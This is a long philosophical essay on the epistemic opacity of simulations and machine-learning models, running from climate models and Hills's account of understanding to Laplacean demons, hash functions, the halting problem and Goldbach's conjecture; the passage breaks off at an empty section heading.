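Beisbart describes three kinds of explanation for why a simulation produced its outcome. His example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office. Its two parts, the atmosphere and the ocean, affect each other once per simulated day. Gregory and Lowe reported in 2000 that the global average sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 m between 1990 and 2100.

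Each explanation is an inference from an initial state to the final one.

| Level | Initial state | What leads to the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The physical state of the computer | The laws of physics, such as those for electric circuits |
| Computation | The numbers in its memory | The steps of the algorithm |
| Model | The state of the modelled climate | The model's equations |

An explanation in terms of hardware or computation ends with voltages or numbers, which must then be translated because the outcome is about the sea. An explanation in terms of computation or the model also has to assume that the levels below work properly. For instance, the model's equations don't explain the outcome if rounding and approximation have made the program depart from them.

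According to Beisbart, the hardware and computational explanations are both too difficult for a human being to know, the hardware one because the outcome depends on tiny details of the machine. But a modeller can know the explanation in terms of the model. She can look up the initial state and the equations, use tests to make a good case that the program solves the equations well enough, and read off the outcome. She then knows that the sea rises by 0.44 m because the model began in this state and follows these equations, and the computer solved them correctly.

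This is knowledge, but it doesn't satisfy much curiosity. If someone asked her why the rise was not 0.32 m, she could only point to the same equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but she would naturally ask how the moon does it.

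Pritchard and Hills also think that a person can understand why something happened without knowing why. Suppose faulty wiring burned down your house, and everyone you might have asked, except one person, would have given you a plausible but false explanation. By luck, you ask the right person. On their view, you may then understand why the house burned down, although your belief is too lucky to count as knowledge. Beisbart does not have to settle whether they are right, because he defines opacity by how difficult it is to know and understand, taken together as a single task.

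### What would make it 0.32 metres?

Hills lists six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. Let p be the outcome and q its explanation, and let p\* and q\* be slightly different from them. The person can

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude that p, or that probably p, from q;
4. conclude that p\*, or that probably p\*, from q\*;
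5. give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
6. give the right explanation, q\*, when told that p\*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how something like a helicopter works but turn out to be badly wrong. This is a good reason to test understanding by what people can do rather than by whether they think they understand.

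Beisbart thinks that four of the abilities are not very interesting for a modeller who already knows why p, because she only has to use what she knows. This slightly overstates her ability to conclude p from q. She can't derive 0.44 m from the equations herself, and can conclude it only because she remembers the computer's answer, which she wouldn't have for an altered case.

Two of the abilities concern altered cases. To reason forwards (the fourth ability), the modeller changes part of the explanation and says what would happen to the sea. She might change the initial state, change an assumption in the model, such as how it treats clouds, or suppose that the computer makes a particular mistake. To reason backwards (the sixth), she starts from a sea-level rise of 0.32 m and says what would have produced it.

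In a simple enough model, both would be easy. Suppose the sea rose at a constant rate r, in metres a year, for the 110 years from 1990 to 2100:

$$\text{rise} = 110\,r$$

A rise of 0.44 m then means a rate of 4 millimetres a year. A rate of 3 millimetres would give a rise of 0.33 m, and a rise of 0.32 m would require a rate of about 2.9 millimetres. Anyone who can do this arithmetic understands why the model gives 0.44 m.

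HadCM3 has no such rate for a modeller to adjust. The rise results from more than a century of interaction between the ocean and the atmosphere, and no formula solves the equations. She could try to approximate the solution by hand, but the model advances half an hour at a time, so 110 years take nearly two million steps, and each step is itself a long calculation. It would be no easier to reason about the hardware.

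When the modeller reasons backwards, she also has to find "the right explanation", as Hills requires. A different cloud scheme, a cooler ocean at the start or a programming mistake might each bring the rise down to 0.32 m, and she cannot tell from the number alone which one did. Either somebody has to tell her what kind of change to look for, or she has to list every change that would produce that figure.

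These abilities would be useful in practice. If a run gives a strange value, someone who can reason back to its possible causes is more likely to find the bug. Someone who understands why the sea rises in the model may also learn something about why it rises in the world.

### Running the simulation again

One objection is that nobody has to work any of this out in their head. A modeller can find out what a different cloud scheme would do by putting it into the program and running it again. Climate scientists routinely run a model many times from slightly different initial states, and Gregory and Lowe compared sea level in two versions of the Hadley Centre model.

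Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, the 110 years would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days. A modeller who can't get that much computer time cannot draw the inference. Even with enough computer time, the wait makes the inference difficult, which is sufficient for opacity.

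This reply makes opacity depend on the available computing power. If a new machine could do the same run in a minute, HadCM3 would become much less opaque, even though nobody had changed the program or learned anything about the climate. Beisbart can accept that, since he set out to measure difficulty, but it means that this part of the opacity is opacity in practice.

The philosopher Johannes Lenhard suggests that scientists can also learn by varying a simulation many times and looking at pictures of the results. They become familiar with the model, and after enough practice they may be able to say what a change would do without running it. Beisbart answers that this training also takes considerable resources and teaches mostly qualitative lessons. A modeller may learn that increasing some parameter brings more rain, but not how much more, which she would need to know to tell 0.44 m from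 0.32 m. The training also covers only changes within the model, so she would need still more runs to learn about hardware faults or other ways of writing the program.

Modellers themselves have said that rerunning a model leaves something to understand. In 2007, Collins and colleagues changed several parameters of the Hadley Centre model, including one for how readily substances spread along certain surfaces in the ocean. The changes had little effect on the ocean's uptake of heat or the rise in global temperature. Although they had found out what happens in the altered cases, they ended by writing that the next stage was to understand why.

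Beisbart considers a quicker argument for dismissing reruns but does not rely on it. Opacity is a relation between people and simulations, so it may seem wrong to count further simulations among the people's own abilities. But scientists run a program to verify it, and it would be odd to forbid them to run it to understand it. Some philosophers also think that a person and her machine can form a single knower. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for such a pair.

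Now suppose that a reasoner can carry out any finite calculation instantly and without mistakes, and that she knows everything about HadCM3 and the computer it runs on. Each run has a fixed number of steps, so she can complete as many runs as she likes. The reply about computing time does not apply to her. Neither does the reply that the lessons are only qualitative, because she does not need to generalise from a few runs. She can calculate the exact rise under a new cloud scheme and work out the effects of a hardware fault from the physics. She does all the calculating herself, so there is no need to distinguish her from a machine that calculates for her.

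She can also reason backwards. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the model has a finite, though enormous, number of possible initial states. She can try them all and pick out every state that leads to a rise of 0.32 m. She can do the same with the settings of the cloud scheme.

That should be enough on Beisbart's account, because he says a simulation would no longer be opaque to an agent who could reliably make the required inferences about altered cases. Susan could not make them because she had checked only a single run.

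This reasoner can say what would happen in any altered case. She might have no general account of why the ocean parameters matter so little, but that is just another outcome she can investigate by varying other things. Anyone who still feels that she is missing something, and so denies that she understands, has to say what understanding requires beyond Hills's six abilities. A natural suggestion is a short account that separates what matters from what doesn't. People certainly need one because they can't keep two million steps in mind, but it is harder to say why she would.

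### From climate models to trained classifiers

Beisbart intends his definition to cover machine learning, and it fits Burrell's remark that people who receive a classification rarely have any concrete sense of how or why the algorithm arrived at it. One example is a network that Esteva and colleagues built in 2017 and trained on labelled images to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles. It did better than dermatologists on new images.

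We need to explain why the network labelled a particular image as melanoma. Why the mole is a melanoma is a separate question, just as explaining the real sea is separate from explaining the simulated sea in the climate model HadCM3. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, thinks that understanding the disease through the network often depends less on looking inside the network than on independent evidence connecting its patterns with melanoma.

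The classifier has two of the three levels of explanation, hardware and a computation. Humans cannot follow the computation in a reasonable time, as Beisbart and Räz remark in a passage quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). The third level is missing, or at least nobody supplies it. HadCM3 has variables for the state of the ocean and the atmosphere, and equations that people wrote to connect them. By contrast, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that trained models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. For example, nobody gave the melanoma network a variable for the irregularity of a mole's edge.

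This makes it harder even to know why the outcome arose. The modeller could cite equations short enough to read. To explain the classifier's output in the same way, someone would have to cite its weights, the image it received and the fact that the computer worked properly, but nobody can take in all the weights.

Sullivan makes a related point about counterfactual relations, which have the form "if this changed, that would change". People who build a climate model put these relations in deliberately. With a trained network, researchers have to extract them afterwards and then make sure they are faithful to how the network works.

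In one respect, though, classifiers are easier to study than climate models. Running a trained classifier on an altered image usually takes a fraction of a second, so anyone who has the network can darken a mole and see whether the label changes. The time reruns take, which mattered so much for HadCM3, hardly matters here. If the melanoma network is still very opaque, part of the reason is the number of things one might change. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels and about 800 million pairs of pixels that one could alter together, so after a thousand quick experiments a researcher would still have no rule for when the label changes.

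One way to look for a rule is to settle for one that holds only near a particular input. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses LIME, a method that fits a simple linear equation to a network's behaviour in a limited range of cases and uses it to identify the features that mattered most. The exclusive-or network shows what such an equation can do. Let its inputs take any value from 0 to 1. Wherever they add up to more than 1, the output is

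$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 2 - x_1 - x_2$$

So near (1, 1), lowering either input raises the output. But where the inputs add up to less than 1, the output is their sum, so lowering either input lowers it. Someone who had only the equation above could reason correctly about small changes to (1, 1), but she would expect an output of 2 at (0, 0), where the actual output is 0.

Critics call explanations like this rationalisations, because the simple equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives different results. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent things on purpose, and people gain much understanding from them. If he is right, Beisbart should not be too dismissive of the modellers' qualitative lessons either. A rough rule makes a method less opaque, even if precise questions remain hard to answer.

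We can also ask why a network has the weights it has. People wrote the equations of HadCM3 and can give their reasons, but a network's weights come from training, which is hard to understand. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of learning would most likely help explain the trained function too, since learning produces that function.

Beisbart leaves it to future research whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation. The answer will be about opacity to human beings, because he defines opacity in terms of difficulty for average scientists, who have human memories, lifespans and budgets. A network could be extremely opaque in his sense and still pose no difficulty for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory. To define opacity in principle, one would have to replace "average scientists" with "every possible reasoner". Because it is unclear what "difficult" means for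 a reasoner without those limits, one would also have to restore the word "impossible", which Beisbart had good reason to leave out.

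## Opacity for every possible reasoner

Beisbart defines opacity by what average scientists find difficult, and Humphreys always defines it relative to a particular agent. Boge and Grünke ask whether a process could be opaque to every agent. One of their examples is the software that simulates particle collisions for ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. About a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation, and a compiler, which translates code into instructions the machine can execute, may turn them into a hundred million. Boge and Grünke presume that no human will ever review all the steps. But the code fixes every step in advance, so the difficulty may be due more to human limits than to the software.

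They define three levels of opacity. In their notation, p is a process, X an agent, t a time and i a piece of information about the process. N(X, t) is the agent's nature at that time, K means "knows", and R means "is relevant to".

$$O(p,X,t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \,\land\, \neg K(X,i,t) \,\land\, R(i,X,t)\big)$$

$$O_e(p,X) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \rightarrow (\neg K(X,i,t) \land R(i,X,t))\big)$$

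$$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,\big(N(X,t)=n \rightarrow (\neg K(X,i,t) \land R(i,X,t))\big)$$

The first two formulas adapt Humphreys's definitions of opacity and essential opacity, and the third is new. If we set aside the agent's nature, a process is fundamentally opaque when every agent, at every time, lacks some relevant information about it. Boge and Grünke add that only a "supernatural" being could overcome fundamental opacity, because anyone who outgrew their nature would then have a different one.

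### What the demon can do

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, to which nothing would be uncertain and the future would be as clear as the past. He thought human astronomy gave a feeble idea of such a mind, so Boge and Grünke treat the demon as an extension of human abilities. Their demon has a more modest job than Laplace's. It can find out an algorithm's starting conditions, compute vastly faster than any human, and trace errors to the hardware or the software. It doesn't have to solve the equations of physics, most of which have no neat solutions, because programmers have already turned them into steps a machine can carry out.

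With this demon in mind, Boge and Grünke conclude that simulations and machine learning are both only "contingently" opaque, their term for practical opacity. The demon could work through every step of the ATLAS software and, given the training data and starting weights, repeat every adjustment that a learning algorithm makes to a network's weights. They allow one possible exception, for ignorance of the physics behind a pattern that a network has found. But somebody could know every step of the network and still not know the physics, because that is knowledge about the world. Boge later writes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that AI adds no new depth of opacity, since all three levels can occur without it.

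Working through every step is enough to predict an output and to check it, but it may not be enough to understand it. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, gives the example of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that friction slows down:

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

Here x is the weight's distance from rest, m its mass, c the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. The equation gives some idea of what the weight will do, but the three possible behaviours become obvious only from its solutions. When m and k are both 1 and c is 1, the weight swings back and forth and its swings gradually die away. If c is 3 instead, it creeps back to rest without swinging. The border is at c = 2, where the weight returns to rest as quickly as it can without swinging.

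Grünke concludes that the demon would have an excellent basis for understanding an algorithm and would probably understand it. A demon that had followed only the run for c = 1 might, like Susan, not know that a border exists. But it could also calculate every altered case, as it could with HadCM3, and the border would then be easy to notice.

### A velocity that no experiment reveals

Boge and Grünke aren't sure that anything is indisputably opaque to everyone. Their candidate comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which each particle always has an exact position and a wave function, ψ, guides its motion. For a single particle of mass m without spin, the velocity is

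$$v = \frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}\!\left(\frac{\nabla\psi}{\psi}\right)$$

at the place where the particle is. (ħ is a constant of nature, ∇ψ describes how the wave function changes from place to place, and "Im" picks out the imaginary part of a complex number.) According to the theory, then, the particle has an exact velocity at every moment. Yet no conceivable experiment can find it out, as Boge and Grünke report from the work of Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì. The claim has to be about particles whose wave function the physicist doesn't already know, because otherwise she could measure the position and calculate the velocity at that moment from the formula.

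This is a reasonable candidate, but it depends on a disputed theory. In many other versions of quantum theory, particles have no exact velocity to know. The example also assumes that a reasoner has to learn about particles by experiment. A demon like Laplace's, who has all the facts about the present state of the world, would know the velocity too.

No part of a computation seems to be hidden from someone with access to the machine in the way that the velocity is. If an algorithm is opaque to every reasoner, it must be for a different reason.

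### Repairing the definition

Boge and Grünke's formula for fundamental opacity doesn't quite capture what they want. Humphreys wrote that an agent *cannot* know all the relevant elements, but their formulas require only that the agent never does. Suppose a computer generates a ten-line program, runs it once and deletes it before anyone looks, so nobody ever knows its steps. If those steps were relevant to everyone, the program would count as fundamentally opaque, although anyone could have read it in a minute.

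Boge and Grünke defend the change by pointing out that what is impossible never happens, a principle that holds in almost every system of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity). But they need the reverse, that what never happens is impossible, which is false. Somebody could count the grains of sand in a particular bucket even if nobody ever does.

It would help to let X stand for possible agents as well as actual ones. They need to do this anyway, because the demon doesn't exist. But they say in a footnote that they will consider only human agents. Taken strictly, this excludes the demon, so its success can't show that a simulation is not fundamentally opaque. If no human ever surveys the ATLAS software, the formula would make it fundamentally opaque, contrary to their verdict. They could answer that the demon is a human with extended powers, since they allow that an agent's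 nature might change, for example through brain implants. But if a demon counts as human, the restriction to human agents excludes almost no one.

The part about the agent's nature causes a similar problem. In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. So if n is human nature, any agent with a different nature satisfies the conditional, whatever that agent knows. If n is the agent's own nature, whatever that is, the first half is always true and could be left out. Boge and Grünke evidently mean the latter, because they paraphrase the formula as covering any agent with any nature. Grünke's later version puts the same conditional into the formula for ordinary opacity. If n is human nature there, every process is opaque to a non-human agent, even one who knows everything about the process.

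Relevance is a more serious difficulty, because it too depends on the agent. Boge and Grünke hold that information about a process is relevant to someone only if she is interested in its output. A shepherd with no interest in particle physics therefore lacks no relevant information about a particle's velocity. Fundamental opacity requires every agent to lack relevant information, so by this formula Bohmian velocities aren't fundamentally opaque, and neither is any other process whose output doesn't interest someone. The remedy is to fix the purpose first and then ask who could achieve it.

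The missing information may also be different for each agent. Suppose a process has two relevant elements, and Anna can only ever learn one while Ben can only ever learn the other. If there are no other agents, the process is fundamentally opaque, even though each element can be known by someone. A stronger definition would require a single element that nobody can know. The weaker definition is closer to Humphreys's, under which any one gap in an agent's knowledge is enough. The two definitions differ little if some possible reasoner could learn from both Anna and Ben. They would give different results if knowing one element somehow prevented a reasoner from knowing the other.

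Boge's later summary puts the missing word back: a process is fundamentally opaque if no one *can* know all its relevant elements. If we write R_g for the elements that are relevant to a purpose g, the definition becomes

$$\text{Opaque in principle for } g:\quad \neg\Diamond\,\exists X\,\exists t\ \forall e \in R_g\ \ K_{X,t}(e)$$

In words, no possible reasoner could ever know every element relevant to g. The definition doesn't specify which reasoners are possible. If they include a being who knows everything without having to find it out, then nothing is opaque in principle and the definition is useless. So anyone who uses it has to say what limits these reasoners have.

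### Is the agent to blame?

Alvarado thinks philosophers have focused too much on the agent. He observes that existing accounts explain opacity by a lack of technical skill, by failures to follow good practice, or by the agent's nature. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes with them, so those limitations can't explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. The first term seems to refer to where the opacity comes from, and the second to what changes it.

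A feature of an algorithm can explain why it is opaque without making it opaque to every possible reasoner. For example, we can say a simulation is opaque because it has a billion steps, which is a fact about the simulation and not about anybody's mind. But a reasoner who can follow a billion steps will still get through it.

Newman's *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of some badly organised programs to poor engineering. If he is right, a scientist who inherits such a program is not to blame for her ignorance, and cleaning up the code would help her more than taking another programming course. The demon, however, could follow the code as it stands, so the opacity is only practical even though it comes from outside the inquirer.

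The demon refutes the claim that opacity arising from the process doesn't depend on the agent's powers, at least for predicting or checking the output of a computation that ends. It doesn't refute the claim that some opacity comes from the process, which is largely a matter of what we choose to emphasise. To defend agent-independent opacity, Alvarado needs a case in which making the agent more powerful would not help.

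### A thousand lines and 10³⁰ paths

Large programs may seem to be opaque to every possible reasoner. The number of paths through such a program is a bigger obstacle than the time needed to read it. At one instruction a second, day and night, somebody could read the hundred million instructions of the ATLAS software in just over three years. Durán and Formanek cited the number of paths against Newman, and Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that it limits the standard methods of correcting errors.

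A branch is a point at which a program does one thing or another depending on some condition, and a path is a complete route through the branches. If a program has one two-way branch for every ten lines, then 1,000 lines contain 100 branches. If these are independent, the number of paths is

$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

At one path a second, testing every path would take about 4 × 10²² years. In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner (2016) then remove the human testers and suppose that the only delay is the roughly three billionths of a second a signal needs to carry each result one metre at the speed of light. The tests would still take more than 100 trillion years, about 10,000 times the 10 billion years they allow for the universe.

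Their ideal reasoner, which they call a "post-human agent", is finite and limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the lifetime of the universe. They conclude that even this agent can't, in general, find out how errors are distributed in a piece of software.

To reach this conclusion, they have to rule out alternatives to testing every path, such as testing a random sample. They object that the errors might not follow any probability distribution, and that a sample could miss the part of the program where the errors don't follow one. But a program with 100 branches has finitely many paths, and a tester can choose among them by tossing a coin at each branch, so it doesn't matter how the errors are arranged. If at least one path in a thousand were faulty, the chance that 3,000 random tests would all succeed would be less than 5 per cent. Sampling cannot rule out very rare errors,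 however. If exactly one path is faulty, a million random tests have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding it.

Another way is to prove that the program is correct. Symons and Horner accept that such proofs exist for programs in restricted languages, including some of the small programs that control devices. They reply that the tools for finding these proofs are themselves software that somebody has to check, and that a tool that can read C++ code has at least 10⁴⁵ paths. But a proof can cover all of a tool's paths at once, as it can for Newman's modules, and people can check a short enough proof by hand. Symons and Horner also rely on the premise that there is no *known* method other than sampling and exhaustive testing, which doesn't rule out that an agent far cleverer than us could find one.

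The number of paths through a program is a poor guide to its opacity. A program that asks 100 yes-or-no questions and adds one to a counter for each yes has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) paths, but a child could predict and explain any of its outputs. Even in a more complicated program with 100 such choices, a single run takes only one path, so someone who wants to know what happened in that run has 100 choices to trace. The number of paths matters to someone who wants to be sure that the program never goes wrong and has no better method than trying every path.

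Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help Alvarado. The post-human agent fails because it runs out of time. Symons and Horner also consider an agent, which they compare to Spinoza's God, that could recognise any finite pattern in software of any finite size before its universe ended. That agent would not face the problem, so the opacity depends on the agent's powers.

### "In principle" as "for any human"

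Many authors who call AI opaque "in principle" don't mean that it is opaque to every possible reasoner. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use the phrase for systems that perhaps no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand. They suggest several reasons. The mathematics or natural laws that govern a system may not yet be known. The system may have many connected layers whose meaning people can't fully identify. Or it may rewrite its own program while it operates, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

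None of these would stop every reasoner. The mathematics may become known, as the word "yet" implies. A better reasoner might be able to identify what the layers mean, even though people can't. And if a system rewrites its program, a complete record of the changes would show which code was running. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle, but by the definition above, their reasons establish only practical opacity.

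This doesn't damage their argument, which is about how soldiers and other people, who can't consult a demon, should use systems they don't understand. But readers can easily mistake a claim about human beings for a much stronger claim about every possible reasoner. The word "structural" has the same ambiguity. In *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) describe opacity as a structural feature of complex models, and mean that a system can resist stable *human* understanding even when it is deterministic and fully specified.

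### From a patient person to a reasoner beyond algorithms

"Any human" and "any reasoner whatever" are far apart, and it helps to put some other reasoners between them.

| Reasoner | What still limits it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A person with ample time | Human speed, memory and accuracy | Learn to program and trace short runs |
| A community with tools | Its budget, its machines and how well its members communicate | Run large simulations and divide up the work of understanding them |
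| A reasoner limited to feasible computation | The number of steps must not grow too fast with the size of the task | Follow every step of any run that a computer can finish in practice |
| A reasoner with unlimited finite computation | Every task must end after finitely many steps | Try every case, as long as there are finitely many |
| A reasoner beyond any algorithm | Whatever limits we choose to leave | Answer questions that no algorithm can answer |

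A community can achieve more than its individual members by dividing expertise among them. Grünke notes that the simulation code specific to ATLAS has about 250,000 lines, with some 70,000 lines of comments, and that developers test whether each new piece changes how the rest works. He doubts that any individual at the laboratory fully understands all the complex simulations there. But he thinks a good collaboration can ensure that, for every available piece of information relevant to accepting a result, some expert has it and can explain it to others. That may justify the collaboration in trusting its software, but it doesn't require any one person to know all the pieces, which matters if understanding requires somebody to see how they fit together.

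Computer scientists usually call a task feasible if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If a task of size n takes n² steps, a task of size 100 takes 10,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, a task of size 100 takes about 10³⁰, as with the paths. Boge and Grünke's demon probably belongs at the level of feasible computation, since they require only that it compute vastly faster than a human being and handle realistic programs. They mention another version, from Roman Frigg and colleagues, that can compute arbitrarily fast and so has unlimited finite computation.

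The two demons would differ in the case of a cryptographic hash function, which is a published procedure that turns a message into a short string of digits called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used example, always returns 256 binary digits. A patient person could compute the hash of a short message on paper, and a computer can do it in about a millionth of a second. But if a hash function is well designed, nobody knows a much better way to find a message from its hash than trying one message after another.

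Suppose a woman writes down her answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and publishes only the hash of the list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If cryptographers are right that there is no shortcut, a reasoner limited to feasible computation could not recover her answers. They have good evidence, because many people have looked for a shortcut without finding one, but nobody has proved that none exists. A reasoner with unlimited finite computation could hash every list and compare each result with the published hash. It would almost certainly find only one match, because there are far more possible hashes than lists.

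Whether the hash function is opaque therefore depends on the task. Anyone who has the list can predict the hash, and anyone shown a list can check whether it is the right one. In Hills's terms, a person with a computer can reason forwards by changing an answer and working out the new hash. But she can't reason backwards from a slightly different hash to a list that would have produced it. So she can know every step of a short, published algorithm and still lack one of the abilities that understanding requires on Hills's account. The obstacle is the number of computations she would have to try, since each one takes the computer almost no time.

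This opacity is practical, because it would disappear with enough time. It may still be permanent, since no person or machine will have 40 trillion years.

The distinction is still useful, because improving the inquirer can remove only practical opacity. People can try to remove it with faster machines, more trained experts, better tools or a shortcut. Boge and Grünke draw the same lesson from their demon, arguing that people can come closer to what it knows by learning what the parts of a program are for and how they interact, even though they will never match its speed. If opacity is principled, none of this will be enough, and people have to change the process or ask a different question about it. Schliesser sets aside whether the opacity of AI comes from physical reality or from a judgement that transparency would cost too much, because he is asking whether a decision-maker can follow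 the steps in time. Somebody deciding whether to pay for research into better tools would need to know which it is.

If a computation ends, a reasoner with unlimited finite computation can always predict its output and check it, so neither task is opaque in principle. But some programs never stop. If a program is still running after a trillion steps, it may be about to stop or it may run forever, and running it for another trillion steps may not show the reasoner which.

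## Questions about programs that no method can settle

A reasoner can't find out that a program never stops just by running it, so some other method is needed. Sometimes this is easy. For example, a program that starts at 5 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 4 will clearly run forever. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method works for every program.

To prove that no method can settle a question, mathematicians needed an exact definition of a method. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time, following a fixed list of simple rules. The more rules such a machine has, the harder it can be to determine whether it will halt (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A program in any ordinary programming language can compute only what some Turing machine can compute. Most researchers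 think the same is true of every algorithm, including any that a person could follow with pencil and paper.

### The halting problem

Suppose somebody has written a program H that always finishes and correctly determines whether any program P halts when it receives any input x:

$$H(P,x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P \text{ halts on } x\\ 0 & \text{if } P \text{ runs forever on } x\end{cases}$$

A program's text is a string of characters, so it can be the input to another program or to the program itself. For instance, a word counter can count the words in its own code.

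With H available, it is easy to write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of a program P as its input.
2. D uses H to compute H(P, P), which is 1 if P halts when it receives its own text and 0 if it doesn't.
3. If the value is 1, D goes into an endless loop. If the value is 0, D stops.

Now suppose D receives its own text as input. If D halts, H(D, D) is 1, so D enters the endless loop. If D runs forever, H(D, D) is 0, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory. Everything in D apart from H is trivial to write, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

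Suppose H(P, x) returns 1 only if program P halts on input x and 0 only if it doesn't, but sometimes returns nothing. Let D be a program that takes a program P, runs H(P, P), then loops forever if the result is 1 and halts if it is 0. Either value of H(D, D) would be wrong, because D would then do the opposite when run on its own code. So H(D, D) returns nothing, and D runs forever because it never gets past its call to H. Anyone who knows that H is never wrong can therefore work out that D never halts on its own code, even though H cannot.

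### What a program computes and how its text looks

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that almost every question about what programs compute is undecidable, just as halting is. A property concerns what a program computes if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Returning 0 for every input is such a property, but containing the word "print" and stopping within a thousand steps are not, because two programs can compute the same thing and differ in either respect. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine which programs have a given property of this kind, unless every program has it or none does.

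The proof turns each such question into a question about halting. To find out whether P halts on x, write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. If P halts on x, Q returns 0 for every input. If P doesn't halt, Q never returns anything. An algorithm that could always recognise programs that return 0 for every input would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties, with some other behaviour in place of returning 0. (If programs that never return anything have the property, one asks about its opposite instead.)

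So no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it meets its specification, whether it computes the same thing as another program, or whether any input would make it return a particular output. Questions about a program's text are often much easier. A reader can count the lines or check for loops, and a program with no loops and no parts that call themselves always stops. Programmers can therefore choose to write only the kinds of programs they know how to check. Newman's proofs about well-designed modules are still possible, because proving something about one program doesn't require a method that works for every program.

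Rice's theorem affects understanding as well as prediction, because understanding, on Hills's account, includes the ability to reason backwards from an altered outcome. With the climate model HadCM3, a reasoner with unlimited finite computation could do this by trying every case. But many programs accept infinitely many inputs, and no general method can determine whether any of those inputs leads to a given output. For some programs, even this reasoner could not tell whether any other input would have changed the output.

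### One program at a time

No reasoner who works by an algorithm, however fast, can answer all these questions, but one who isn't limited to algorithms might. For example, a reasoner could spend half a minute on the first step of a program and half as long on each step as on the one before. After a minute she would have completed infinitely many steps and could see whether the program ever stopped. No known physical process works like this, but the idea isn't contradictory. Even she couldn't determine whether every program that can consult her halts, because one of them could do the opposite of whatever she predicted. Whether halting is opaque in principle therefore depends on which reasoners we count as possible.

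It also matters whether we are talking about all programs or about one. Turing's argument shows that for every algorithm H there is some program on which H fails:

$$\forall H\ \exists (P,x):\ H \text{ fails on } (P,x)$$

It is easy to confuse this with the claim that some program defeats every algorithm:

$$\exists (P,x)\ \forall H:\ H \text{ fails on } (P,x)$$

For any particular program and input, some algorithm correctly answers whether the program halts. The program either halts or runs forever, so either the algorithm that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever" is right. For the same reason, some table lists the right answers for any finite collection of programs. An algorithm can print the right answer without anyone knowing that it is right, so someone still has to find that out. But undecidability doesn't show that this is impossible for any particular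 program.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will stop. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for two primes that add up to each one. It finds 2 + 2 for 4, 3 + 3 for 6 and 3 + 5 for 8. It stops if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. There are only finitely many pairs to try for each number, so every stage of the search ends.

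A program can test each even number above 2 in turn and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so the program halts only if he was wrong. Computers have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved that there are none. Anyone can understand every instruction in the program and still not know whether it halts. A reasoner with enough time will find an exception if one exists, but needs a proof to know that none does, and mathematicians may yet find that proof.

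Whether a program halts can depend on a famously difficult problem. In 2016 Adam Yedidia built a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A machine's states are its internal settings, which determine how it responds to each symbol on the tape. Yedidia's co-author Scott Aaronson announced both machines in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the primes are distributed. For ten years nobody knew whether the second machine would halt.

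In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by his employer Anthropic, had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says two groups have "full confidence" in it, but notes that further scrutiny is to come. If the proof is correct, Yedidia's machine runs forever. Mathematicians can now be confident of that, but they expect to spend months studying the proof to learn why it works.

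### A machine that set theory cannot settle

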